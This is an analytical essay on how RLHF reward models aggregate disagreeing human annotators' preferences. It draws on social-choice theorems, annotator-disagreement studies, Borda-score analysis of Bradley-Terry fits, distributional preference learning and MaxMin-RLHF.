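Disagreements often involve both facts and values. In *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, a paper on RLHF, Kristian González Barman, Simon Lohse and Henk de Regt reject the ideal of keeping moral and political values out of the search for knowledge. One of their reasons is inductive risk, the idea that how much evidence a person should demand before accepting a claim depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. For instance, two pharmacists may agree on the exact chance that one tablet will cause a bleed and still disagree about whether to call it safe.

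They also argue that people's social positions affect what they notice. Primatologists, for example, focused on the role of males in social hierarchies until more women entered the field and drew attention to the active role of females. If people with different values also tend to know different things, a developer who removes the less knowledgeable annotators may unintentionally change the mix of values.

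Decision theorists separate beliefs from values, at least in theory. They describe a person's beliefs by the probabilities she assigns to possible states of the world, and her values by a utility function over outcomes. She prefers the act with the higher expected utility. In 1954 Leonard Savage gave axioms under which a person's preferences between acts determine both her probabilities and her utilities.

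This suggests a natural way to combine people's preferences. The group first pools its members' probabilities, giving more weight to those who know more. It then combines their utilities, using whatever weights seem fair, and chooses the act with the highest expected utility for the group. But this procedure can reject an act that every member prefers.

Suppose two people judge a pair of chatbot responses, one recommending that their town build a bypass and one opposing it. One, a shopkeeper, wants more visitors and thinks there is a 90% chance the bypass will bring them. The other, a resident, wants fewer and thinks there is a 90% chance the bypass will keep them away. Each values the result they want at 1, the opposite result at -2, and having no bypass at 0.

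| | Chance of more visitors | Value if more | Value if fewer | Expected value on own beliefs | Expected value at a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | 0.9 | 1 | −2 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Resident | 0.1 | −2 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.5 |

Both prefer the response that recommends the bypass. Yet whatever happens to the number of visitors, one of them gains 1 and the other loses 2. If the group counts their utilities equally, the bypass has a total value of −1 no matter how likely each outcome is, so the group rejects it even though both members want it.

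Unequal weights can remove the conflict in this example. If the shopkeeper gets nine tenths of the weight on both beliefs and values, the pooled chance of more visitors is 0.82 and the bypass has a value of 0.27. But if the resident would lose 8 if more visitors came, the bypass's value to the group would drop to −0.22. She would still favour it, since its expected value on her own beliefs is 0.1. As long as the resident has some weight, a suitable choice of numbers will produce the same conflict.

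Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved a general version in 1979. They considered rules in which the group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities, and its utilities only on the members' utilities. In outline, they showed that if such a rule can handle every combination of beliefs and values and satisfies unanimity (the group prefers A to B whenever every member does), it must follow a single member.

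Philippe Mongin's 1995 theorem suggests that letting the group handle beliefs and values together is unlikely to solve the problem. He took a single fixed group and required only that its preferences satisfy Savage's axioms and unanimity. If the members' beliefs and values are diverse enough (roughly, if nobody's are a mixture of the others'), the group's preferences must be those of one member. Mongin also showed that, with enough diversity, no group preference satisfies a stronger form of unanimity, in which one person's strict preference decides the matter when everyone else is indifferent.

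Perhaps the group should sometimes ignore unanimity. The shopkeeper and the resident agree for incompatible reasons, a pattern Mongin called spurious unanimity. In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler gave the example of two gentlemen who agree to a duel because each is confident that he will win. At least one of them is badly wrong about his chances, so their agreement gives others little reason to think the duel is a good idea.

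Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed that a group should have to follow its members' unanimous preference only when they agree on the relevant probabilities. They showed that the group's probabilities can then be a weighted average of its members' probabilities, and its utilities a weighted sum of theirs. The two sets of weights can differ, so a pharmacist could have more say about drugs without having more say about how daughters should treat their mothers. But the group may overrule something every member wants, which people who care about self-government may find hard to accept.

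To use this proposal, a developer would need to know annotators' beliefs and values separately, which a pairwise comparison doesn't reveal. The shopkeeper and the resident would both vote for the same response, and their agreement would look like ideal data. But after the bypass opened and somebody counted the visitors, one of the two annotators would want to change their vote.

### What annotators disagreed about

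In *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues investigated why annotators disagreed about real responses. They used MultiPref, which has four judgements of each pair of responses, and HelpSteer2, in which three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The original HelpSteer2 release had combined these scores, so they obtained the individual ones.

A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all of them reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators on each side found their preferred response significantly better.

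The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
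| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in the responses | 14% | 24% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual predilections rather than annotators' errors. They report that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. This is good evidence against the common practice of treating every dissenting vote as noise. It is weaker evidence that annotators have different values, because a predilection need not reflect a value.

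One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. An annotator who chose the shorter one may like short answers, or may think this user wanted one. Similarly, annotators comparing an easier and a harder explanation of Schrödinger's cat may disagree about how much physics the user knows, which is a factual question they were given no way to settle.

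The category for mistakes in the responses is just as mixed. Some annotators may miss a mistake through lack of attention or knowledge, while others may notice it but think it matters less. The researchers cite earlier work in which annotators' judgements of correctness agreed almost perfectly with their judgements of overall quality, so an annotator who misses a mistake will probably prefer the wrong response.

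The disputes over safety and refusals look most like conflicts of value. In one MultiPref example, two responses answer a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One rejects the idea and the other offers suggestions. Safety accounts for 16% of the disagreements in MultiPref and differences between refusals for 20%, but neither accounts for any in HelpSteer2. The amount of value conflict in a dataset therefore depends heavily on which prompts it includes.

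The figures are rough. In a sample of 50 pairs, a share of 20% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The three labellers agreed only moderately on the exact set of causes (Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.59 and 0.58). More importantly, the researchers inferred the causes by reading the pairs, so the reasons they identified are sensible but may not be the ones these annotators had.

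### Experts and outsiders judging the same designs

A more direct way to study expertise is to randomly assign the same material to people with different backgrounds. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues did this with grant proposals at a research university, which gave them 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. They argue that scores depend systematically on how far a proposal is from the evaluator's field.

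Lane, Szajnfarber and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Project Feasibility Drive Technological Innovation?*, used designs from a series of NASA contests for a robotic arm to attach to Astrobee, its free-flying robot for work on a space station. The researchers recruited 374 evaluators through Freelancer.com and gave each ten designs, chosen at random from a pool of 101. Evaluators scored each design from 1 to 7 for feasibility, novelty and overall quality. A few did more than one round, bringing the total to 3,850 evaluations.

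The researchers counted people as robotics experts if they got at least 13 of 17 questions right on a skills test and had worked in the field for at least two years. They counted people as aerospace experts if they reported having worked in the industry.

Experts in robotics or aerospace scored the same designs about 0.4 points lower for feasibility than people without that expertise did. They also gave more weight to feasibility and less to novelty when they judged overall quality. For people without robotics expertise, an extra point of feasibility was associated with 0.553 extra points of quality, and an extra point of novelty with 0.374. For robotics experts, the figures were 0.710 and 0.287. Aerospace experts showed nearly the same pattern.

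These weights are different enough to reverse a choice. Suppose everyone agrees that one design is a point more feasible than another but two points less novel. The weights imply that robotics experts will rate its quality 0.14 points higher than the other design's, while people without robotics expertise will rate it 0.20 points lower. Correcting the non-experts' opinions about feasibility would not remove this disagreement.

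Lane and colleagues' design can't establish that the feasibility scores reflect beliefs while the weights reflect values. Experts may put more weight on feasibility because they know what happens to a project built around an unworkable part, in which case the weights partly reflect knowledge. The researchers also couldn't assign expertise at random, and people who like reliable machines may be more likely to become engineers. Since nobody observed how good the designs were, there is no way to tell whose weights led to better judgements, or to calculate a competence weight for anyone.

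People with expertise in both fields put less extra weight on feasibility than their expertise in each field separately would predict. Evaluators' comments may explain why, since experts in one field tended to discuss the details of components, while experts in both tended to discuss how the whole design worked. If more knowledge keeps changing the weights, at least part of the difference in weights probably comes from knowledge.

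In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) used the same data to ask whether people with similar expertise have similar preferences. They looked at the variation in quality scores that no function of feasibility and novelty can explain, which they call irreducible error. If all evaluators consistently combined the two scores in the same way, this error would be zero.

| Evaluators | Evaluations | Irreducible error | 95% interval |
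|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise in both fields | 89 | 0.41 | 0.24 to 0.60 |
| Expertise in one field | 719 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.79 |
| Expertise in neither | 3,042 | 0.85 | 0.77 to 0.92 |
| All | 3,850 | 0.85 | 0.79 to 0.92 |

On the seven-point scale, the unexplained spread is about 0.6 points for experts in both fields and 0.9 for everyone together. Kitch and Shah interpret this as evidence that people with more similar expertise have more similar preferences, though only the group with both kinds of expertise differs clearly from the rest.

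That group has only about nine people, since it made 89 evaluations at ten each. A few people who are each consistent can look like a group with shared preferences. Feasibility and novelty scores can also combine in 49 ways, so 89 evaluations offer few cases in which two people gave the same pair of scores. The hypothesis is plausible, but I wouldn't put much weight on the size of the gap.

Experts within a single field also differ in how they combine criteria. Kitch and Shah analysed reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, where reviewers score papers for soundness, presentation and contribution before giving an overall rating. They estimated how reviewers as a group turn the three scores into a rating, then replaced each reviewer's rating with the one that pattern implies. This changed nearly 16% of the outcomes in a simplified model of the conference's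 decisions. Some of those changes may reflect merits or flaws that the three criteria don't cover, so the figure probably overstates the effect of different priorities alone.

### Who judges, and what they can choose from

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked raters about their values, which the Astrobee evaluators and the annotators of ordinary preference data had told researchers little about. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to census data in Britain and the United States. Participants first answered a survey about themselves, described their values in their own words, and rated how important various qualities are in a language model. They then talked with 21 models and rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

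In the survey, participants largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They disagreed much more about whether it matters that a model reflects their values, which had an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. So people differ both in their values and in how much they think a chatbot should reflect them.

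Kirk and colleagues asked each participant to hold two conversations about anything, two about something important to them and two about something controversial in their community. The researchers told the models to respond in 50 words or fewer so that length would not affect the ratings. This should reduce the influence of the most common cause of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*. The 8,011 conversations are therefore better suited to studying values than most preference data.

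Participants wrote their own prompts, so usually only one person rated any given response. If a Brazilian and a Briton give different scores to responses about abortion, they may have different values, or they may have asked different questions and received different answers. The qualities that participants called important in the survey also correlated only weakly with the reasons they gave for their choices in conversation. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may explain the weak correlation. Until the cause is known, a participant's stated values are an uncertain guide to why she preferred a response.

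Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that demographic labels such as nationality or age identify groups to compare but do not explain why any individual holds a belief. A difference between two countries' ratings could come from religion, schooling or recent news coverage.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) controlled the responses more closely. They wrote 60 everyday prompts and prepared three responses to each, two at opposite ends of a value dimension and one balanced. Most prompts concerned one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. The pollster YouGov recruited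 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 prompts and, for each, chose among the three prepared responses and a default response from a Llama model.

The responses were designed to differ along a known dimension, so a person who keeps choosing the traditional one gives fairly direct evidence about her values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 along the dimension and averaged each person's scores. Most people in every country were near the middle, but substantial numbers leaned towards each of the four combinations of extremes.

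Some of that spread must be chance. If the prompts divide evenly between the two dimensions, each person saw about seven prompts on each. If people picked among the three prepared responses at random, their average scores would center on 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. So the spread of scores overstates how much people's values differ, though the differences aren't necessarily small.

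The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same prompts, and used another model to place the answers on the two dimensions. The models' answers in English were almost all on the secular and self-expression side, while 59% of people scored as more traditional, or more concerned with security, than any of the models. Chance affects this figure as well, because each person's score averages far fewer prompts than each model's.

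The finding about the range of responses doesn't have that weakness, and it matters more for how developers collect preferences. They usually have a model produce several responses to a prompt and ask annotators to choose among them. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues drew four responses from a model in the usual way, an average across models of only 15% of the sets included a response with traditional values, and 30% included one with survival values. (Their text gives the share of sets with no such response as 60–80%, which doesn't quite match these averages.) Making the models' choice of words more random did not reliably widen the range.

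Annotators, however diverse, can only reveal preferences among the responses they are shown. If an annotator who has lost a relative would like a reply that draws on her faith, but all four responses are secular, her choice may show which one is shortest or kindest, but not that she would prefer a religious reply. Annotators may therefore agree only because the responses don't differ in ways they would disagree about.

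The researchers changed the instructions to ask one model to write four responses together that represented diverse values, without specifying which values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely to appear in the same set. The share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose to 53%.

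Community Alignment, a dataset built with this method, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree about the same responses, which PRISM rarely allows. The typical annotator made 67 comparisons, enough to look for consistent patterns in their choices. For 44% of the comparisons, annotators also explained their choice in writing.

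The explanations may help separate beliefs from values, but annotators did not report their factual beliefs separately. Someone who prefers a religious reply for a grieving stranger may be expressing her own faith, or may think that such replies comfort more people.

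## What a single score learns from people who disagree

Disagreement among annotators is a problem for a single reward model only if fitting one to their choices leaves somebody worse off. The argument that it does has five premises:

1. Annotators disagree about which responses are better, and not only because some of them make mistakes.
2. A score fitted to their pooled comparisons leaves out facts about their preferences that a developer would need in order to treat them fairly.
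3. The fitted score settles their disagreements by a rule that the developer did not choose and might reject.
4. A policy trained on that score serves some groups worse than a policy trained for them alone would.
5. These losses come from using a single score, and not from how developers collect comparisons or fit a score to them.

If all five premises are true, Casper and colleagues were right that one reward function cannot represent a diverse society. The first is well supported, since annotators often disagree about length, tone and safety even when none of them has misread anything. The second and third can largely be settled with mathematics, and the fifth is the weakest.

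### Different populations, the same comparisons

A Bradley–Terry score reflects only how often annotators choose a response. Responses A and B therefore get equal scores whether annotators are evenly split between strong preferences for each or are all indifferent and pick at random. In both cases, training leaves the relative probabilities of A and B as they were in the starting model. This is harmless if people are indifferent, but if they are divided, many users will get a response they strongly dislike.

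Comparisons also leave out how much people care. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an example in which everyone values A at 0, half the population values B at 3, and the other half values B at −1. B is worth 1 on average. If the two halves instead value B at 1 and −3, it is worth −1 on average. Annotators choose B half the time in both cases, so no method can determine from their choices alone whether B is better or worse than A on average.

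Adding a third response doesn't always help. Suppose half the population ranks three responses B, A, C and the other half ranks them C, A, B, making A everybody's second choice. In another population, half rank them A, B, C and half C, B, A, making A the favourite of one half and the last choice of the other. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, so a developer who sees only the percentages for each pair can't tell whether A is a compromise or a divisive response.

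Pooling can even favour an option that nobody likes. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated two coffee drinkers, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes it hot. For each comparison, the simulation picked a drinker at random, offered two coffees at random temperatures, and recorded the choice but not who made it. A model trained on these choices as if one person had made them all learned to serve lukewarm coffee. Lukewarm coffee wins a fair share of comparisons against both hot and iced, because the iced-coffee drinker prefers it to hot and the hot-coffee drinker prefers it to iced.

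The researchers found the same pattern in text. One simulated annotator liked sentences of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the other liked sentences of 30 to 50. A language model trained on their pooled choices wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator would have wanted. When the researchers instead simulated a single annotator who liked short and long sentences but not medium ones, the model learned to write both short and long sentences. So a single score can represent one person's preference for both extremes, but in this experiment it failed to represent two people who each preferred a different one.

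### How the fit ranks responses

What a Bradley–Terry model does with conflicting choices is easiest to work out in an ideal case. Assume that the data are unlimited, that annotators compare every pair equally often, and that the fit is unrestricted, meaning that any response can get any score. The fitted model then ranks responses by Borda score, the average share of people who prefer a response to a randomly drawn alternative. The proof has four steps:

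1. Take one pair, y and z. Let P be the share of annotators who prefer y, and Q the share that the current scores predict. Raising y's score slightly changes the loss on this pair at the rate Q − P. The loss falls if the prediction was too low and rises if it was too high.
2. The score of y affects every comparison that includes y. At the best fit, no small change to it reduces the total loss, so the differences Q − P across all of y's rivals add up to zero.
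3. The average predicted share for y therefore equals its average observed share, which is its Borda score.
4. Suppose y has a higher score than x. The model then predicts that y does better than x against every third response, and that y wins more than half of its comparisons with x. So y has the higher average predicted share and, by step 3, the higher Borda score. If y and x have equal scores, the same reasoning gives them equal Borda scores, so the two rankings match.

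Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 3 to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the result for annotators with hidden differences and showed that it holds even when developers add a common penalty that keeps scores from growing too large.

The ranking may not put the most popular response first. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

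| Response | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

B gets the highest score, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. The fitted scores predict that 42% prefer A to B, 78% prefer A to C (the true figure is 60%), and 82% prefer B to C (the true figure is 100%). Each prediction is off by about 18 points, but the two predictions for A average 60%, as step 3 requires.

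C is nobody's favourite, but including it changes whether A or B scores higher. If annotators compare only A and B, A scores higher than B by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Adding C puts B ahead, because everyone prefers B to C while 40% prefer C to A. Training can turn this small change in the scores into a large change in behaviour. If β is 10 and A and B start out equally likely, a policy trained without C produces A more than 50 times as often as B, while one trained with C produces B more than 20 times as often as A. In practice, the alternatives are usually whatever responses a language model generated, and near-copies of one response can also shift the scores.

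Ranking B first isn't obviously a mistake, because nobody ranks B last, while 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring widely acceptable responses, and report the classic complaint that this gives bland responses an advantage over distinctive ones. The third premise is therefore true for a developer who thinks the majority's favourite should win, but false for one who would have chosen the compromise. Developers can also apply several other voting rules to the same pairwise percentages.

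The example also seems to contradict Casper and colleagues, who say that the majority wins when preferences differ. The majority does win when there are only two responses, because a response's Borda score is then the share of people who prefer it. It also wins when two camps rank all the responses in opposite orders, because the response the larger camp prefers wins each comparison by the same margin. In the example, the majority loses under Borda because its favourite is the minority's last choice, while the minority's favourite is the majority's second choice. Some developers make majority rule explicit by taking a vote on each pair and training only on the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of pairwise majorities they win. Under that rule A comes first in the example, with two wins to B's one and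 C's none.

Annotators who understood this would have a reason to lie. If more than a third of the larger camp pretended to prefer C to B, B's Borda score would fall below 0.6 and A would come first.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. It includes who the annotator is, which instructions she followed, and even a passing lapse of judgement.

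In their main example, a company trains a chatbot to help American high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they like responses that mention the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather read about something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for most students and much worse for those who need the grant to afford college.

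Suppose 80% of the students have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant then raises utility by an average of 1.2 units per student. But 80% of students prefer a response that leaves it out, so that response scores higher by ln 4, or about 1.39.

The researchers explain the result by rewriting the Borda score as a response's average percentile across everyone's individual rankings. A low-income student who badly needs the information can do no more than rank the response first, and someone who only mildly prefers it can do the same.

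In another of their examples, a response loses even though it has majority support and the highest average utility. Response A is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, B is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and C is worth 2 to everyone. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and 60% of people prefer A to each of the others. B still gets the highest fitted score, because 90% prefer it to C.

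Hidden context doesn't always distort the ranking. If it shifts the utility of each response by a random amount, drawn independently from the same distribution, the fitted score still ranks responses by average utility under mild conditions. Careless clicks may come close to this pattern, but income doesn't fit it, because income changes the value of information about the Pell Grant far more than that of advice about essays.

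**Predicting a spread of scores.** Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method for detecting hidden context, which they call distributional preference learning. Their reward model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simpler version the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the chance that an annotator prefers y to z is

P(y over z) = Φ((μ(y) − μ(z)) / √(σ(y)² + σ(z)²))

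where Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. Training looks for the means and standard deviations that make the recorded choices most likely. A second version gives each response a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores. The spread is meant to reflect differences between annotators or situations, so it need not shrink as the dataset grows.

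With only two responses, the method can't distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one, because it predicts an even split whenever the responses have equal mean scores, whatever their standard deviations. It needs more responses to detect the difference. A divisive response sometimes loses to poor ones and sometimes beats excellent ones, while a response that everybody finds mediocre does neither.

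The researchers first tested the method in a simulation where each option was a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number to everyone. Options from 0.8 upwards were worth twice their number in half of the comparisons and nothing in the other half. Option 0.9 is therefore worth 0.9 on average, more than any option below 0.8, but its Borda score is only about 0.5, the same as option 0.4's. An ordinary reward model gave scores close to the Borda scores. The distributional models correctly gave a wide spread to the options above 0.8.

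They then used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators had judged half of its comparisons by which response was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. The researchers trained reward models on both halves together, without labels showing which standard applied. They tested the models on pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

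| Reward model | Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement with helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, mean score | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, cautious score | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, mean score | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
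| Ten scores, cautious score | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the first percentile of a response's predicted range. Harmful answers to jailbreaks tend to be helpful by one standard and terrible by the other, so their ranges are wide and their first percentiles low. With ten possible scores, the cautious version nearly halved the ordinary model's failure rate but lowered agreement on helpfulness by two points. The researchers tested only the reward models here, not a chatbot trained on them, so the effect on a chatbot's behaviour is less certain.

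They also calculated what fraction of the variation in scores the responses themselves explain, attributing the rest to hidden context. In the bell-curve version this fraction was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the combination. In the ten-score version it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the hidden standard, since the fraction was lowest for the combined data. But 0.53 is the value for the combined data in the first version and for the harmlessness data alone in the second, so a developer can't interpret the number without something to compare it with. Careless annotators would also lower the fraction, so a low value doesn't prove that people's values differ.

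In training, the cautious score is still a single number per response, the first percentile. The developer has chosen a different rule for combining judgements, in which a strong objection outweighs a lot of approval. That rule makes sense for instructions on how to commit a crime, but it would not help the low-income students, because the response about the Pell Grant is the divisive one and the rule would lower its score further.

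### How much a minority loses

The fourth premise is about the trained policy. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, tried to prove a minimum for what a group loses when it has to share a reward model. They divide the population into groups, each with its own reward function. They then compare a policy trained on everyone's pooled preferences with one trained for a single group, judging both by that group's reward function minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The difference is the group's alignment gap, and their theorem states that

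gap ≥ β² × λ × ε × (1 − η) / (64 × L × D²)

As before, a larger β means a weaker penalty (they define β the other way round, so it appears in the denominator of their formula). The other terms are:

- η is the group's share of the feedback, so 1 − η is everyone else's share.
- ε measures how unusual the group is. It is the distance between this group's choice probabilities and those of some reference group, minus the largest distance between any other group and the reference group. The theorem applies only if ε is above zero.
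- D is an upper limit on the length of the vector of features that describes a response. The theorem assumes that each reward function is a weighted sum of these features.
- λ measures how much a change in the feature weights must change the rewards. (Formally, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the features.) If two features always occur together, λ can be zero, and then the theorem guarantees nothing.
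- L is 1/c, where c is a probability below which no response may fall.

The most important part is ε × (1 − η). Suppose one group prefers A to B 90% of the time and everyone else does so 20% of the time, so ε is 0.7. If the group supplies a tenth of the feedback (η = 0.1), the pooled share preferring A is 27%, which is 63 percentage points below the group's own share. If it supplies half (η = 0.5), the pooled share is 55%, or 35 points below. These gaps equal 0.7 × (1 − η). The pooled data therefore describe a group's preferences worst when the group is small and its preferences are unusual.

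The theorem gives little idea of how large the loss is. Language models give most possible texts a probability close to zero, so L is very large and the guaranteed gap is tiny. The published proof also contains an error: it squares the distance between the shared and the group-specific reward model, then substitutes a lower bound for that distance without squaring it. Correcting this makes the guaranteed gap even smaller, though still above zero.

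Chakraborty and colleagues call their theorem an impossibility result. It puts a lower limit on the gap between a shared policy and one group's ideal, unlike the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for combining rankings can meet a certain list of requirements. If two groups have different ideal policies, any shared policy will leave a gap for at least one of them, even if it is trained without a single reward model. This is also true of the alternative they propose, which trains one policy to maximise the reward of the worst-off group.

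In their first experiment, they trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews, using simulated feedback in which 80% of annotators wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. With a single reward model, GPT-2 learned to write positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. But the two preferences don't directly conflict. A review can be both positive and short, and GPT-2 wrote such reviews when it was trained for the worst-off group. A single score that fitted the pooled data ideally would also rank these reviews first. Between two equally positive reviews, the majority has no preference and the minority picks the shorter, so the shorter one wins about 60% of the time. The failure therefore suggests that the reward for brevity was too weak to have much effect in training. It doesn't show that a single score can't satisfy both groups.

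The second experiment is a better test because its groups want incompatible things. GPT-4 played two groups of annotators, one that wanted answers a primary school pupil could easily understand and one that wanted answers only a doctoral student in the field could understand. The researchers trained a single reward model on different mixtures of the two groups' preferences and measured how often it agreed with each group on test data.

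| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

The score's accuracy on the minority's preferences falls from 0.704 to 0.42, which is worse than chance. Most of the fall happens by the time the majority is twice the minority's size. Some loss is unavoidable, because when the groups disagree about a pair, any single score is wrong for one of them.

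A developer could easily miss this. The last column weights both groups equally, but developers normally test a reward model on data with the same mixture as the training data. Weighted that way, accuracy is about 69% at both 1:1 and 10:1, even though at 10:1 the model gets most of the minority's comparisons wrong.

The evidence about the policies trained on these reward models is weaker. GPT-4 compared their answers with the starting model's, and the win rate by the minority's standard fell from 52% to 45% as the mixture went from 1:1 to 10:1. The test used only 50 prompts, so the margin of error is about 14 points and the difference could be chance. Real groups are also less uniform than annotators simulated from a one-sentence instruction. I think the fourth premise is true for groups whose preferences conflict, but mainly because a shared policy cannot suit both, which is clear without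 the theorem. How much a real minority loses is still an open question.

### Whether the single score is to blame

Some of the losses come from using comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people could report their utilities as numbers on a common scale, an ordinary least-squares fit would give each response its average utility. In the Pell Grant example, telling students about the grant would then get the higher score. Such numbers are hard to get. Casper and colleagues warn that people's ratings are often poorly calibrated, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't make one person's units equal to another's. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

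Even with perfect ratings, a single score can hide disagreement. If half the population values response A at 5 and response B at −5, and the other half does the reverse, both responses average 0, just as they would if nobody cared. Any method that gives each response one number for everyone will treat the divided population and the indifferent one alike.

A developer can avoid that loss by letting the score depend on the user. An ordinary reward model takes a prompt and a response as inputs, and a developer can add a description of the user. The model is still a preference function, because it gives each response a single number for a given user, but it can now rank the simple explanation first for a pupil and the technical one first for a doctoral student. The same change would let the college chatbot mention the Pell Grant to students who need it.

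Reward models already do some of this when the prompt contains the right clues. Siththaranjan and colleagues first trained theirs on the original HH-RLHF labels and found that the models could tell which standard to apply, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. To create a case where the prompt gave no clue, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. Their results therefore describe what happens when the context is missing, which was not the case in the dataset Anthropic released.

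The fifth premise is therefore false for many disagreements about what suits different users. Developers do need to know something about those users, and they can't learn it from training data that don't record who made each choice. Dumoulin and colleagues distinguished their two coffee drinkers without knowing who had made which choice, but the same approach failed with sentence lengths.

Some conflicts remain even when the developer knows everything about the users, because people also care about what a chatbot tells others. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where they call their claim about a diverse society "trivial" and describe it as a limitation of AI alignment in general, not just of RLHF. They also doubt that modelling each evaluator separately would solve the problem, since no system can be aligned with several groups whose views conflict.

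For the woman who asked about ibuprofen for her mother, a reward model that accurately represented her values could predict whether she would welcome advice to press her mother to see a doctor. But her mother, who hates seeing doctors, might want the chatbot to leave that advice out, and the daughter will read only one answer.

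## Scoring answers on several named dimensions

When the daughter asks about ibuprofen, one annotator may prefer the response with more medical detail, while another may prefer the one that leaves the decision to her mother. A single score combines both considerations, so a developer who sees a low score can't tell which one caused it. Many developers therefore choose several dimensions in advance, such as thoroughness and respect for the patient's choices, and score each response on all of them.

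Human annotators, or an AI model acting as a judge, first rate a set of responses on each dimension. A reward model learns to predict those ratings, so it gives any new response a vector of scores. Training a policy usually requires one number, so the developer combines the scores with weights:

total = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r₁ is the response's score on the first of n dimensions and w₁ is that dimension's weight. This is the additive form from multi-attribute utility theory.

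### From marked errors to rubrics

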